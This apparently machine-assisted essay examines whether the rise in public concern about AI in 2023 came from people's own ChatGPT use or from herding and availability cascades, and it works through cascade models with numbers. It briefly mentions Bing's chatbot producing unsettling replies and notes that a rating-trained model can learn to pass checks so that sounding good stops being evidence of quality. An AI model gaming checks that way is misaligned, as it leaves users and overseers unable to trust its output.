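# First-Hand ChatGPT Use and Herding as Explanations of Public Concern About AI in 2023

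## The question and the events of 2023

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) rose sharply in 2023. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT, a program from the American company OpenAI that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. It also coincided with a series of public warnings from well-known researchers and executives that AI could do great harm or even end humanity. Because all this happened within about six months, it is hard to tell what caused the rise. People may have tried ChatGPT, or the stronger model GPT-4 that followed it, and drawn their own conclusions. They may also have become alarmed because they saw that others were.

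Two people could each tell a pollster in June 2023 that AI worries them, but for different reasons. One is a translator who paid for access to GPT-4 in April, gave it a contract that would have taken her an afternoon to translate, and got back a draft she could almost have sent to the client. The other is a bus driver who has never used a chatbot but read in the newspaper that several hundred experts feared human extinction. The poll counts both as worried, although the translator's worry is based on something she saw and the driver's on what he knows other people think. A neighbour who talked to both would learn something new about AI from the translator, but would hear only what the newspaper had already printed from the driver. This doesn't make the driver unreasonable, since most people form most of their beliefs about medicines or bridges in the same way.

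Economists call what the translator learned at her desk a private signal, meaning information that a person has and others cannot see directly. The driver has no private signal about AI and is following other people. When many people converge on one view by following each other, it is usually called herding. An informational cascade is a stricter case, in which people act the same way whatever their private signals tell them, because what they have seen others do outweighs those signals. A teacher might try ChatGPT, catch it inventing a book, and conclude that it is a toy. She then sees that her colleagues, the newspapers and the head of the company that made it are all alarmed, decides that they must know something she does not, and says that she is alarmed too. Anyone who looks to her for guidance learns that another sensible person is worried, but not that ChatGPT invented a book. Once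 enough people reason as she does, the number of worried people can keep growing even though the evidence behind their worry has not.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a belief spreads because repetition makes it seem plausible and dissent becomes harder. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the belief need not be false, so a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a mistaken one. If people in 2023 were mostly following each other, the number of worried people would be poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

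### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) asked users to report faults and listed several known ones, including "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company seems not to have expected so much interest. Willison (2023) reproduced an account of the launch in which employees bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president reported a million within five days.

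On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose then published a disturbing conversation with it. His article became known as the story of the chatbot that tried to break up his marriage, and Microsoft's chief technology officer later described it as one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt dated the turn in public discussion to this story.

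GPT-4 followed on 14 March. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported OpenAI's claim that it scored higher than ChatGPT on tests such as the bar exam. The company was offering it to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. People who used only the free version that spring were therefore not using GPT-4, and the translator belonged to a smaller group than ChatGPT users as a whole.

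The same month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers to sign, did so on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. Any comparison of polls or search records with the letter's timing has to allow for the week between these dates.

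On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the March letter. The worries Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* were fairly down to earth: fake text and images, lost jobs and "bad actors". But Hinton also said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

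On 30 May, six months after ChatGPT's release, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Roose's conversation with Bing had unsettled readers in February, so some of the public learned of both the chatbot's odd behaviour and the experts' warning from the same reporter.

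### Use, observation and alarm

The translator's experience is first-hand use. The bus driver heard other people's warnings, which this report calls alarm. Roose's readers were in between, because they saw what a chatbot had written without using one themselves. This report calls that second-hand observation, which also includes seeing screenshots and demonstrations.

Second-hand observation, such as reading a transcript of someone else's chat, differs from both first-hand use and herding. Unlike a warning, a transcript contains real outputs, so a sceptical reader can look at the words and decide that the machine was only imitating a film script. But someone has chosen the transcript, probably because it was strange, and it may come with an interpretation attached. Weiss-Blatt recounts that the printed version of Roose's story carried parts of the exchange under a headline saying that the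 chatbot had "creeped me out".

Trying ChatGPT first-hand also provides more independent evidence than reading a widely shared transcript, which matters a good deal for the cascade question. Signals are independent when their errors are uncorrelated, so that each adds something new. A thousand people who each try ChatGPT on their own work collect something like a thousand signals, though these overlap because everyone is testing the same product. A thousand people who read the same transcript share one signal, so a very widely read article adds much less independent evidence than its readership would suggest.

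Warnings about AI also vary in how much evidence they offer. Some are bare assertions by eminent people. The pause letter cited two reports on GPT-4's abilities in a footnote to its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Readers who followed the footnote would have found second-hand evidence, gathered and reported by OpenAI and other researchers. Most people presumably knew the letter only from headlines.

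### General concern and extinction concern

The first arguments over ChatGPT were about ordinary worries, that students would use it to cheat and writers would lose work. Freethought Blogs' *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (2023), a post from early June, describes how the subject then "took a very dark turn" as warnings about the future of humankind filled the media. Weiss-Blatt, whose perspective is otherwise very different, also says that concerns about copyright and cheating came before warnings of extinction.

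Extinction concern, a person's stated worry that AI could end or threaten humanity, may have different causes from general concern, which covers jobs, cheating, fake news and the rest of daily life. The polling company YouGov (2023) reported that 17% of Britons had apocalyptic first thoughts about AI, while 52% thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. A translator who watches GPT-4 draft her contract learns something about her job, but it is much less clear that she learns anything about extinction, which depends on systems that did not exist in 2023. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) thought that even most signatories of the May statement believed runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee.

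The public record often does not distinguish the two. One paragraph of the pause letter contained questions about whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, take over all the jobs, and outnumber and replace human beings. People with very different fears could sign the letter, and Weiss-Blatt reports that many signatories did not consider AI an existential risk. Newspaper readers could not have known this from the list of names alone.

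The order of events is only weak evidence for the alarm explanation of extinction concern. People had ChatGPT for months before talk of extinction became prominent, but Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 arrived in the same months as that talk, and both gave people more to be uneasy about than the first ChatGPT had.

### Three explanations and who holds them

The own-use explanation holds that people became concerned because they tried the tools and were struck by what the tools could do. Few named writers defend exactly this view, and the nearest argument concerns evidence more broadly. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post written for people who work on AI safety, says that the early behaviour of Bing's chatbot, along with the press furore over it, seemed to move some sceptics to take the dangers more seriously. To the extent that it credits the chatbot's behaviour, the post supports the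 view that people were responding to evidence. But most of those sceptics probably met the evidence second-hand, and the post gives an impression that minds changed without counting them. A reader who commented under Weiss-Blatt's article made the general case more bluntly. He wrote that the people warning about AI had said the same things for over a decade, and that few listened while the only AI anyone knew was Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft's old office software.

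That comment contains the best argument for the first-hand use explanation. If the warnings were old and the products were new, the products look like the cause. But the warnings also changed in 2023, coming from more famous people and appearing in far more newspapers.

Weiss-Blatt makes the fullest case for the alarm explanation. In her account, the Bing story set off a headline competition, the two open letters fed it, and organisations funded by rich donors were behind the letters. She estimates that the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers, had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, took a similar view in remarks reprinted by The Living Library. She said there was no more evidence of existential danger than in 1950 and that "Ghost stories are contagious". On the day of the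 May statement, Lazar and colleagues objected to "alarming the public with ambiguous projections", an objection that assumes the alarm was reaching people.

Weiss-Blatt documents the supply of alarm about AI. Her figures show who funded the messengers, but not whether readers believed the message or whether the messengers were the reason they did. To make that link, the alarm explanation needs a psychological mechanism. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, describe a possible one, the illusory truth effect, by which people tend to believe what they have heard repeatedly. They suggest that someone who sees many headlines about existential risk may come to believe in it whatever the evidence. This is a hypothesis, which they did not test on the public of 2023. They also point out that repetition would work just as well for companies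 that keep saying their products are safe.

The mixed explanation holds that using ChatGPT, or watching others use it, made AI seem real, and that prominent voices then told people what to make of it. YouGov described the year in roughly this way, with ChatGPT capturing the public imagination while warnings from senior figures made the headlines. Fast Company Middle East's *Will AI wipe out humanity?* puts more emphasis on alarm. It describes a public mood that went within months from excitement over ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to "deep existential dread", asks whether two popular apps could have put humanity on a path to extinction, and calls the extinction story "engineered to go viral". In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researchers Lajoie, Sridhar and colleagues say they think the fear is misplaced, and they attribute the "frenzy of concern" to the release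 of tools like ChatGPT among people who already knew the story from Hollywood.

One earlier episode gives slight support to an explanation that combines first-hand use and herding. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the press that the company's language model was sentient, and the news coverage was sceptical. One might say that a startling claim about AI failed to catch on when few people had anything to compare it with. But the comparison with 2023 is weak, because Lemoine was one engineer making a claim about sentience, while the signatories of 2023 were hundreds of specialists making a claim about danger.

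A mixed account also fits almost any pattern of facts unless it includes a specific prediction. The natural one is that warnings should have raised concern more among people who had used or seen a chatbot than among people who had not. The warnings could also come first, so that someone who read them before trying ChatGPT found it eerie, when a month earlier they would have found it merely amusing.

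### Has anyone called 2023 a cascade?

No writer appears to have explained public concern in 2023 as a cascade in the strict sense. Roy-Stang and Davies use "availability cascade" as another name for the illusory truth effect, which is a looser meaning than Kuran and Sunstein's. Lichtenberg describes an informational cascade, in which people rationally stop weighing their own judgment and copy the group, but he applies it to September 2026, when the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 100 million views. He describes 2023 in nearly opposite terms, saying that AI was then "mostly a story of astonishment", that there was no public backlash to build on, and that Hinton's warning had to persuade on its merits.

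Supporting the strict claim would require finding people like the teacher, who reported alarm because others were alarmed even though their own sessions with ChatGPT had reassured them. People like the bus driver, who had no signal of his own and deferred to experts, would not be enough. None of the writers who blame the panic on headlines looked for people like the teacher.

Before 2023, herding may also have kept some experts quiet about AI risk. According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and one purpose of the statement was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. If that is right, some experts had kept their worries private because everyone around them seemed calm, and the signatures revealed concern that already existed. A critic would answer that the signatories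 did not reach their views independently. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), which followed the funding of AI safety work, found "a tightly networked series of communities" that gathered on the same web forums and used the same career advice. Shared forums don't prove copying, because people seek out others who already share their worries. But they do mean that 350 signatures should count as fewer than 350 independent opinions, though nobody knows how many fewer.

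## What cascade models predict about private evidence

A series of matching opinions is usually much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, and economists can calculate how much weaker under stated assumptions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the best-known calculation. Everyone in its model reasons correctly and wants only to make the right choice, with no taste for conformity or fear of punishment for dissent, yet most people end up ignoring what they found out for themselves.

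### Two signatures and a third person

Suppose the staff of an office decide one at a time, in a fixed order, whether to sign a petition for strict rules on AI. At the start, AI is equally likely to be dangerous enough to need the rules or safe enough not to. A person who signs gains half a point if AI is dangerous and loses half a point if it is safe, so she should sign if she thinks danger is more likely than not. Each person has tried a chatbot in private and come away either alarmed or reassured. If AI is dangerous, each has a 70% chance of being alarmed, and if it is safe, a 70% chance of being reassured. People can see who signed or refused before them, but not how anyone else's session went.

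The petition is an illustration, since the 1992 paper covers adopting or rejecting any behaviour. The 70% is an assumption, not an estimate of how informative a chatbot session is. The example also needs a rule for ties, and in the 1992 model a person whose evidence is exactly balanced tosses a coin.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey of the field. Ann has only her own session to go on, so she signs if it alarmed her. If she signs, Bob knows that her session alarmed her. If his session alarmed him too, he signs. If it reassured him, the two sessions cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

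Carol sees two signatures and has to compare how likely they would be if AI were dangerous and if it were safe. If AI is dangerous, Ann signs with probability 0.7. Bob then signs if he was alarmed (0.7), or if he was reassured and the coin came up for signing (0.3 × 0.5), so his total probability of signing is 0.85. The chance of two signatures is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If AI is safe, the same steps give 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. Two signatures are therefore about 3.05 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

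Suppose that Carol's own session reassured her. A reassuring session is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if AI is safe. Dividing the 3.05 by 2.33 leaves odds of about 1.31 to 1 in favour of danger, a probability of 57%, so Carol signs. She would also have signed if her session had alarmed her. Dan, who comes next, can work this out, so he learns nothing from her signature. He faces the same choice she did and signs too, as does everyone after him. Even with a thousand signatures, the petition would reflect only Ann's and Bob's sessions, and Bob's may have reassured him.

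Carol is in much the same position as the teacher who caught ChatGPT inventing a book and said she was alarmed anyway. Carol thinks danger is only slightly more likely than safety, but a petition or a two-option poll would record her as simply worried.

With the same figures, if AI really is dangerous, the first two people start a correct cascade (both sign) with probability 0.595 and a wrong one (both refuse) with probability 0.195. The remaining 0.21 is the chance that one signs and the other refuses. Their sessions must then have differed, so the evidence is even again and Carol starts afresh, as if she were Ann. The chance that ten people get through without a cascade is 0.21^5, or roughly 1 in 2,400. In the long run a cascade is almost certain, and it is correct with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%.

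Someone who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so the thousandth person in the queue gains only five percentage points from watching the 999 others. Nine people who compared their sessions and went with the majority would be right 90% of the time, because they would be pooling private information that the signatures don't reveal.

### When private evidence beats the crowd

Carol gave in because her evidence was too weak. The two signatures put the odds at 3.05 to 1 in favour of danger, so to outweigh them a contrary session must be right more than 75.3% of the time. A session that is right 75% of the time gives odds of exactly 3 to 1, which is just too low, and one that is right 76% of the time gives 3.17 to 1, which is enough. The threshold is the same for the thousandth person as for Carol, because nobody after Bob has added any evidence.

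This figure depends partly on the assumption that a person with balanced evidence flips a coin. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues instead let her follow her own signal. Two signatures then show that both Ann and Bob were alarmed, which raises the odds to 5.4 to 1, and Carol's session would have to be right more than 84% of the time to outweigh them. Under either assumption, a cascade can lead people to ignore private evidence that is as good as the early signers', but not evidence that is much better.

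The translator who tested GPT-4 on a contract might have that better evidence, at least about translation. Suppose she joins the queue after two signatures, and a session that is right 80% of the time has reassured her, so she refuses to sign. If her colleagues know how good her evidence is, her refusal lowers the odds to about 0.76 to 1. That is close enough to even that the next person goes back to relying on his own session, which ends the cascade and lets information flow again. If her evidence were right more than about 88% of the time, the next person would copy her refusal whatever his own session showed, and a new cascade would start the other way.

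The translator's better evidence will sway her coworkers only if they know it is better. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that when someone departs from the crowd for no reason the others can see, later people act as though she had done what was expected. If her coworkers believe she used the same free chatbot as everybody else, they will treat her refusal as a mistake.

The translator's signature would also have been stronger evidence than Carol's. If she had been alarmed and signed, her colleagues would have known that she could have refused, and the odds of danger would have risen from about 3 to 1 to about 12 to 1. The same reasoning applies to how much weight the public should have given the experts who signed letters in 2023. Even the three-hundredth signature adds a good deal of evidence if the expert would have refused had her own research pointed the other way, but a signature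 adds none if she would have signed regardless.

When the well-informed people speak also matters. If Ann's session is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob defers to her at once, and so does the rest of the office. The crowd is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if Ann had been no better informed than the others. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their elders. The order in 2023 was closer to the opposite, as eminent researchers spoke in March and May, when many members of the public had yet to form a view.

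### People with no evidence of their own

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) can include people with no private evidence, such as those who had never tried a chatbot. It begins with an example about two restaurants. People think restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, 51% to 49%. A hundred people arrive one after another, each with a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the 51% and also chooses A. The third is then in the same position as the second, and all hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

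In Banerjee's full model there are many options, only one of which is right, and some people have no signal at all. They copy someone who seems to have one. When the first two people make the same choice, the second may have known nothing and merely copied the first. Banerjee shows that the third person should join them anyway, even if her own signal points to a different option. The first person must have had a signal as good as hers, and someone who was right is slightly more likely to have a follower. The presence of people like the bus driver therefore gives an early opinion a little extra support.

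In Banerjee's model, a person whose private signal matches a choice someone else has already made should always follow that signal, even against a large crowd. There are so many wrong options that two people would almost never pick the same one by chance. This might apply to someone who reads about a disturbing chatbot conversation and then has one just like it. But the argument holds only if the signals are independent, and those of two people testing the same product aren't fully independent.

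Banerjee calls the harm each follower does to those who choose later a "herd externality". In his restaurant example, if the second diner had acted on her own tip, everyone behind her would have learned something from her choice. He finds that a large enough population might agree in advance to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices. Applied to 2023, this suggests that the public would have been better informed if more people had tried the tools before hearing the warnings.

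### Evidence of unlimited strength

With the 70% signal, no session can be more than 70% accurate, which limits how strong anyone's private evidence can be. Smith and Sørensen (1996) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that crowds can settle permanently on the wrong answer if and only if such a limit exists.

Two examples from the 2021 survey illustrate the difference. Suppose each person's session produces a score s between 0 and 1, with higher scores pointing to danger. In the first example, a score of s is s/(1 − s) times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. A score of 0.5 is then uninformative, 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1, and 0.99 gives 99 to 1, with no upper limit. In the second example, the ratio is (0.5 + s)/(1.5 − s), which never exceeds 3 to 1 in either direction, so no session can overturn the crowd's odds once they have passed 3 to 1. In the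 first example, however large the crowd's odds have grown, there is always some small chance that the next person's session will outweigh them, and over a long queue that chance is enough to correct a mistaken crowd.

Smith and Sørensen also distinguished herds from cascades, which people often treat as the same thing. When there is no limit on how strong private evidence can be, nobody is ever in a strict cascade, because a strong enough signal would always have changed their action. People still end up acting alike. So even if nearly everyone expressed concern in 2023, that would not show that they were in a cascade or that they were mistaken.

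How much people can learn from a chatbot session probably depends on the question. If they can learn a lot about jobs but little about extinction, as the translator's case suggests, cascade models predict that their own use would correct mistaken views about jobs much more readily than those about extinction.

Smith and Sørensen (2000) found that learning can also stall when people's preferences vary, even if nobody conforms. Beliefs settle at a point where people can no longer learn anything decisive from past choices, and each type of person continues to split between the two actions. Something like this might happen with AI. If I know that a neighbour is worried but don't know whether she is nervous or well informed, I learn little from her worry.

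### What new public information does

Newspapers and product launches can give everyone the same information at once, and cascades are surprisingly easy to break this way. In the office example, suppose that after a thousand signatures everyone reads a report that points towards safety, and that such reports are right 60% of the time, which makes them less reliable than any one person's session. The next person whose own session was reassuring will refuse to sign, because the report and the session together outweigh Ann's and Bob's signatures, and the other 998 signatures contain no evidence. Any report that is right more than 57% of the time would have the same effect.

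Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public information, the crowd has settled on the correct choice by the thousandth person with probability 0.81. An average of one public release of information per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

They also describe a New Mexico village where 84 growers could choose a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. Adoption rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. They read this as a possible wrong cascade that corrected itself. First-hand experience also overturned a popular choice here, although eating corn every day is a much better test of corn than a few evenings with ChatGPT are of AI.

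Because cascades are brittle, a modest amount of reassuring evidence should have ended the worry of summer 2023 if that worry was a cascade. But the calm before ChatGPT may have been a cascade too, in which people were unconcerned about AI because everybody else seemed to be. In that case a small public shock, such as the launch itself or the Bing transcript in February, could have been enough to make people rely on their own evidence again. A sudden change of opinion would then be a sign that little evidence supported the earlier opinion, and we could infer little from it about the strength of the new evidence.

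The mere suspicion that the facts have changed can have the same effect. In another of the 1992 examples, private signals are right 90% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that the correct choice switches after the hundredth person. The crowd then has a more than 9% chance of reversing its behaviour, nearly twice the chance that the correct choice has switched. ChatGPT gave almost everyone a reason to suspect that the facts about AI had changed.

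Public information can also do harm if it comes too early. According to the survey, a public signal that is only slightly more accurate than each person's private one leads everybody to follow it from the start, as the office followed the slightly better-informed Ann. If readers thought Roose's conversation with Bing was a better guide than anything they could find out themselves, they were all relying on evidence from one evening.

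### Availability cascades

In all these models, a private experience counts in proportion to its accuracy, and it can contradict the crowd as easily as support it. The theory of availability cascades works differently. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) were trying to explain public alarm about risks in consumption and the environment, such as the contamination at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built over buried chemical waste. Their later chapter, *Controlling Availability Cascades* (2012), centres the process on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Talk about a danger makes it come to mind more easily, which leads to more talk.

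Vivid personal experiences feed this process well, since people usually recall what happened to them more easily than what happened to strangers. A man whose chatbot told him something creepy in February will remember it in May when he hears that experts fear extinction. The memory makes the warning feel true, even if the remark was no evidence of extinction risk. On this account, first-hand use and alarm work together, because use supplies the memory and headlines keep bringing it back. This is a version of the mixed explanation, though less flattering than the one in which use is genuine evidence.

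Kuran and Sunstein's theory includes a social motive that the 1992 models lack. People endorse a belief partly because they learn from what others seem to think and partly because, Kuran and Sunstein argue, they misstate their views in public to keep others' good opinion. Carol does think danger is more likely than not, but a colleague who signs to avoid an argument may not. Comparing what people say in company with what they tell an anonymous survey could separate the two motives, since the colleague's answer might change and Carol's would not. An online poll should therefore pick up rather little of the conformity that comes from wanting others' good opinion.

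The theory also includes "availability entrepreneurs", activists who try to start such cascades to advance their agendas. Weiss-Blatt's account of donors and open letters closely fits this description, though Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns can do good as well as harm.

### Is saying that one is worried an action?

The 1992 models concern choices such as adopting a new seed or accepting a paper for a journal, where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries her faces no consequences, even if she is wrong. She has little reason to weigh her own ChatGPT session carefully against other people's views, as Carol does, but she also has little reason to suppress what she saw. So it isn't obvious whether people should follow others more or less when answering polls than when making consequential choices.

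Opinions also come in degrees, which greatly affects whether the model predicts a cascade. Suppose the people in the office stated a probability aloud instead of signing or refusing. After two signatures, Carol would say 57% if her session had reassured her and 88% if it had alarmed her. Dan could tell from the number which it was, and her information would reach everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when actions respond to even small differences in belief, cascades do not form and later people eventually learn the truth. A cascade could still begin if the highest permitted answer were 75%, because everyone whose belief was above that would give the same answer. A poll option such as "very concerned" might work like that, since it groups people who are fairly sure with people who are certain.

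People also explain themselves. The translator who looks worried also tells you about the contract. Bikhchandani and colleagues model the case in which people see only one another's actions, and they point out that free and credible communication would lead people towards the right answer. The survey calls the case in which everyone sees everyone else's signals the observable-signals regime, and there crowds eventually get it right. If the public in 2023 had been swapping accounts of what ChatGPT did, their concern would have combined evidence from a great many sessions.

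Real conversation probably falls somewhere in between. People pass on the story about the creepy chatbot but forget the time it wrote a decent letter, and they repeat a famous researcher's conclusion without his reasons. A headline reporting that 350 experts fear extinction gives the number of signatories but omits their own experience with chatbots. The queue is also unrealistic because Carol decides only once, whereas a worried person can try GPT-4 in June and change her mind.

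The strict model seems to fit the experts better than the public. Leaving Google or signing a statement that colleagues may mock is a visible act that carries personal risk, and other researchers could see who had done it before deciding whether to join. If the general public was also following others, the looser theory of availability cascades seems to describe that process better.

### Five tests

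The own-use, alarm and mixed explanations make different predictions, and there are five places to check them. Each has a weakness.

The simplest check is how many of the worried people had used the tools at all. If 15% of adults had tried a chatbot and the share of worried people rose by 20 points, their own use could account for at most 15 of those points, even if every user had gone from calm to worried. The difference in concern between users and non-users is more informative but easier to misread. People who already like technology tend to try it first, so users could be calmer than non-users even if using a chatbot made each of them somewhat more worried. A strict cascade predicts a small gap between the two groups and, more specifically, that users whose sessions alarmed them express the same concern as users whose sessions reassured them. This second prediction is hard to test because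 hardly any polls include a question about how the session went.

Timing can separate the explanations only roughly, because GPT-4 and the pause letter arrived within about two weeks of each other. Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not removes the problem of self-selection, but an experiment in a later year tests people who have already heard the warnings. Laboratory studies of how people weigh their own information against other people's raise separate questions. The reasons people give are direct evidence of how they see their own change of mind, but an availability cascade would lead them to cite a personal experience even when repetition was the main cause.

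| Test | Own use | Alarm | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of worried people who had used the tools | Most of the newly worried had used them, and the rise in concern is no larger than the number of users allows | No higher than in the population as a whole, with many worried people who had never tried a chatbot | Users are over-represented, but many of the rest had seen outputs second-hand |
| User gap | Users are more worried than similar non-users, especially those who saw the strongest models | No gap, or users are calmer because some sessions reassured them | Users are more worried mainly where they had also heard the warnings |
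| Timing | Concern follows the spread of use from December 2022 and rises again among people who got GPT-4 | Concern jumps after the letter in March, Hinton's departure and the May statement, and extinction concern jumps most | Warnings have little effect before ChatGPT and a much larger one after it |
| Effect of randomly assigned use | Using a chatbot raises concern even without any warning | Using one changes little or lowers concern, while reading warnings raises it | Warnings raise concern more among people assigned to use a chatbot |
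| Reasons people give | What the tool did when they tried it | Experts, headlines and other people's worry | An experience of their own that a warning led them to see differently, or the reverse |

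## How much one person's use of ChatGPT can show about danger

The office example assumed that every chatbot session was 70% accurate on a single question, whether AI is dangerous. A real session is much stronger evidence about some worries than about others. Combining many users' evidence is a separate problem, because a million people who tried the same program may together have learned little more than a hundred did.

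### What a session can shift

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence was equally likely either way.

Suppose the translator thinks before her test that there is a 25% chance GPT-4 can do most of her routine contract work, which is odds of 1 to 3. She would expect a good draft 90% of the time if it can, and 15% of the time if it can't, because some contracts are easy. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.15, or 6, so a good draft raises her odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

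She puts the probability of a second claim, that people will one day lose control of AI, at 5%. A good draft is likely whether or not this claim is true. If the probability of a good draft is 90% when the claim is true and 80% when it is false, the ratio is 1.125 and her 5% becomes 5.6%. These figures are invented, but the two ratios would still differ greatly under most reasonable changes to them. A ratio of 6 is also enough to outweigh the two signatures in the office example, which put the odds at about 3 to 1, but a ratio of 1.125 is far too small.

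More sessions help only if each one adds evidence. In a worked example in *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on reliable problem-solving, each check is four times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one, a ratio of 4. Five passed checks raise confidence from 55% to 99.92%, but any number of checks with a ratio of 1, which pass right and wrong answers equally often, would add nothing. It would take about fifteen independent sessions with a ratio of 1.125 to match one with a ratio of 6. The translator's fifteenth contract is hardly independent of her first, since the same model translated both.

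A session with ChatGPT can be indirect evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. That would require very powerful systems to arrive and people to fail to control them. Suppose a translator thinks there is a 20% chance that such systems will arrive and a 10% chance that people will fail to control them if they do, which makes a 2% chance overall. GPT-4 then writes a draft translation that astonishes her. She thinks the chance of seeing a draft that good was 80% if powerful systems are on the way and 30% if they aren't. Her estimate that they will arrive should rise from 20% to 40%. If she keeps the 10% estimate, her overall estimate doubles to 4%.

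Her own experience with ChatGPT has reasonably doubled her concern. But no number of impressive drafts can raise it above 10%, which is her estimate of the chance that people would fail to control systems that do not exist yet. She can only get that estimate from arguments or from people she trusts. The own-use explanation can therefore account for some concern about extinction, mostly among people who already thought that control might well fail. This conclusion is close to the mixed explanation.

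Faults are harder to interpret than successes. A book that ChatGPT invented is strong evidence that it makes things up, but it could be taken as evidence for or against the view that AI will be hard to control. The teacher took it as a sign that the program was a toy. Someone else might conclude that OpenAI had released a product it could not stop from giving false information. OpenAI's launch post listed this fault, so anyone who had read the post should have expected it and barely changed their mind.

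Users can also overrate what they see. The translator could check her draft line by line, but a client who doesn't read the language would see only fluent prose. *Odds Law* shows that a check stops being evidence once the source of the answers has learned to pass it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so sounding good is weaker evidence of a good answer from ChatGPT than from a stranger. Exam results were even harder to check. A user could type in a question from a past exam, but most people knew GPT-4's bar exam score only from OpenAI's claim.

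Uneventful sessions with a chatbot are weak evidence that it is safe. If a chatbot did something seriously harmful once in 10,000 sessions, a person who used it a hundred times would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A hundred uneventful sessions are therefore almost as likely with that chatbot as with one that never does serious harm (a likelihood ratio of 0.99). People who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, so they may feel more reassured than this evidence justifies.

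### Which worries a user could check alone

The worries that people voiced in 2023 differed greatly in how much of them a single user could test.

| Worry | What a user could find out alone | What the user had to take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Students cheating | Whether ChatGPT writes a passable essay on a set question | How many students were handing such essays in |
| Errors and invented facts | How often it is wrong on a subject the user knows well | How often it is wrong elsewhere, and who acts on the mistakes |
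| The user's own job | Whether it can do the day's tasks | Whether employers and clients will pay less as a result |
| Jobs in general | Very little outside the user's own trade | Forecasts, and reports from other trades |
| Fake text and propaganda | That it can write a convincing fake article in seconds | Whether anyone spreads such articles widely, and whether readers believe them |
| Loss of control | That its makers cannot prevent every strange or forbidden answer | Whether stronger systems would act against people, and whether people could stop them |
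| Extinction | Nothing direct | Arguments and the judgment of experts |

Even on the first three worries, a user could learn what the tool can do but not what other people would do with it. The translator knows that GPT-4 can draft a contract, but not whether her clients will notice or will still want a human to sign off on it.

Seeing a chatbot behave strangely was the closest a user could get to first-hand evidence about loss of control. Someone who coaxed Bing's chatbot into a disturbing reply in February 2023 learned that one of the world's largest companies had released a product whose behaviour it had not foreseen. That is evidence about how well companies control chatbots, but to expect a system that overpowers people, the user also needs an argument that later systems will be far more capable and no easier to control.

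### A million users, the same few models

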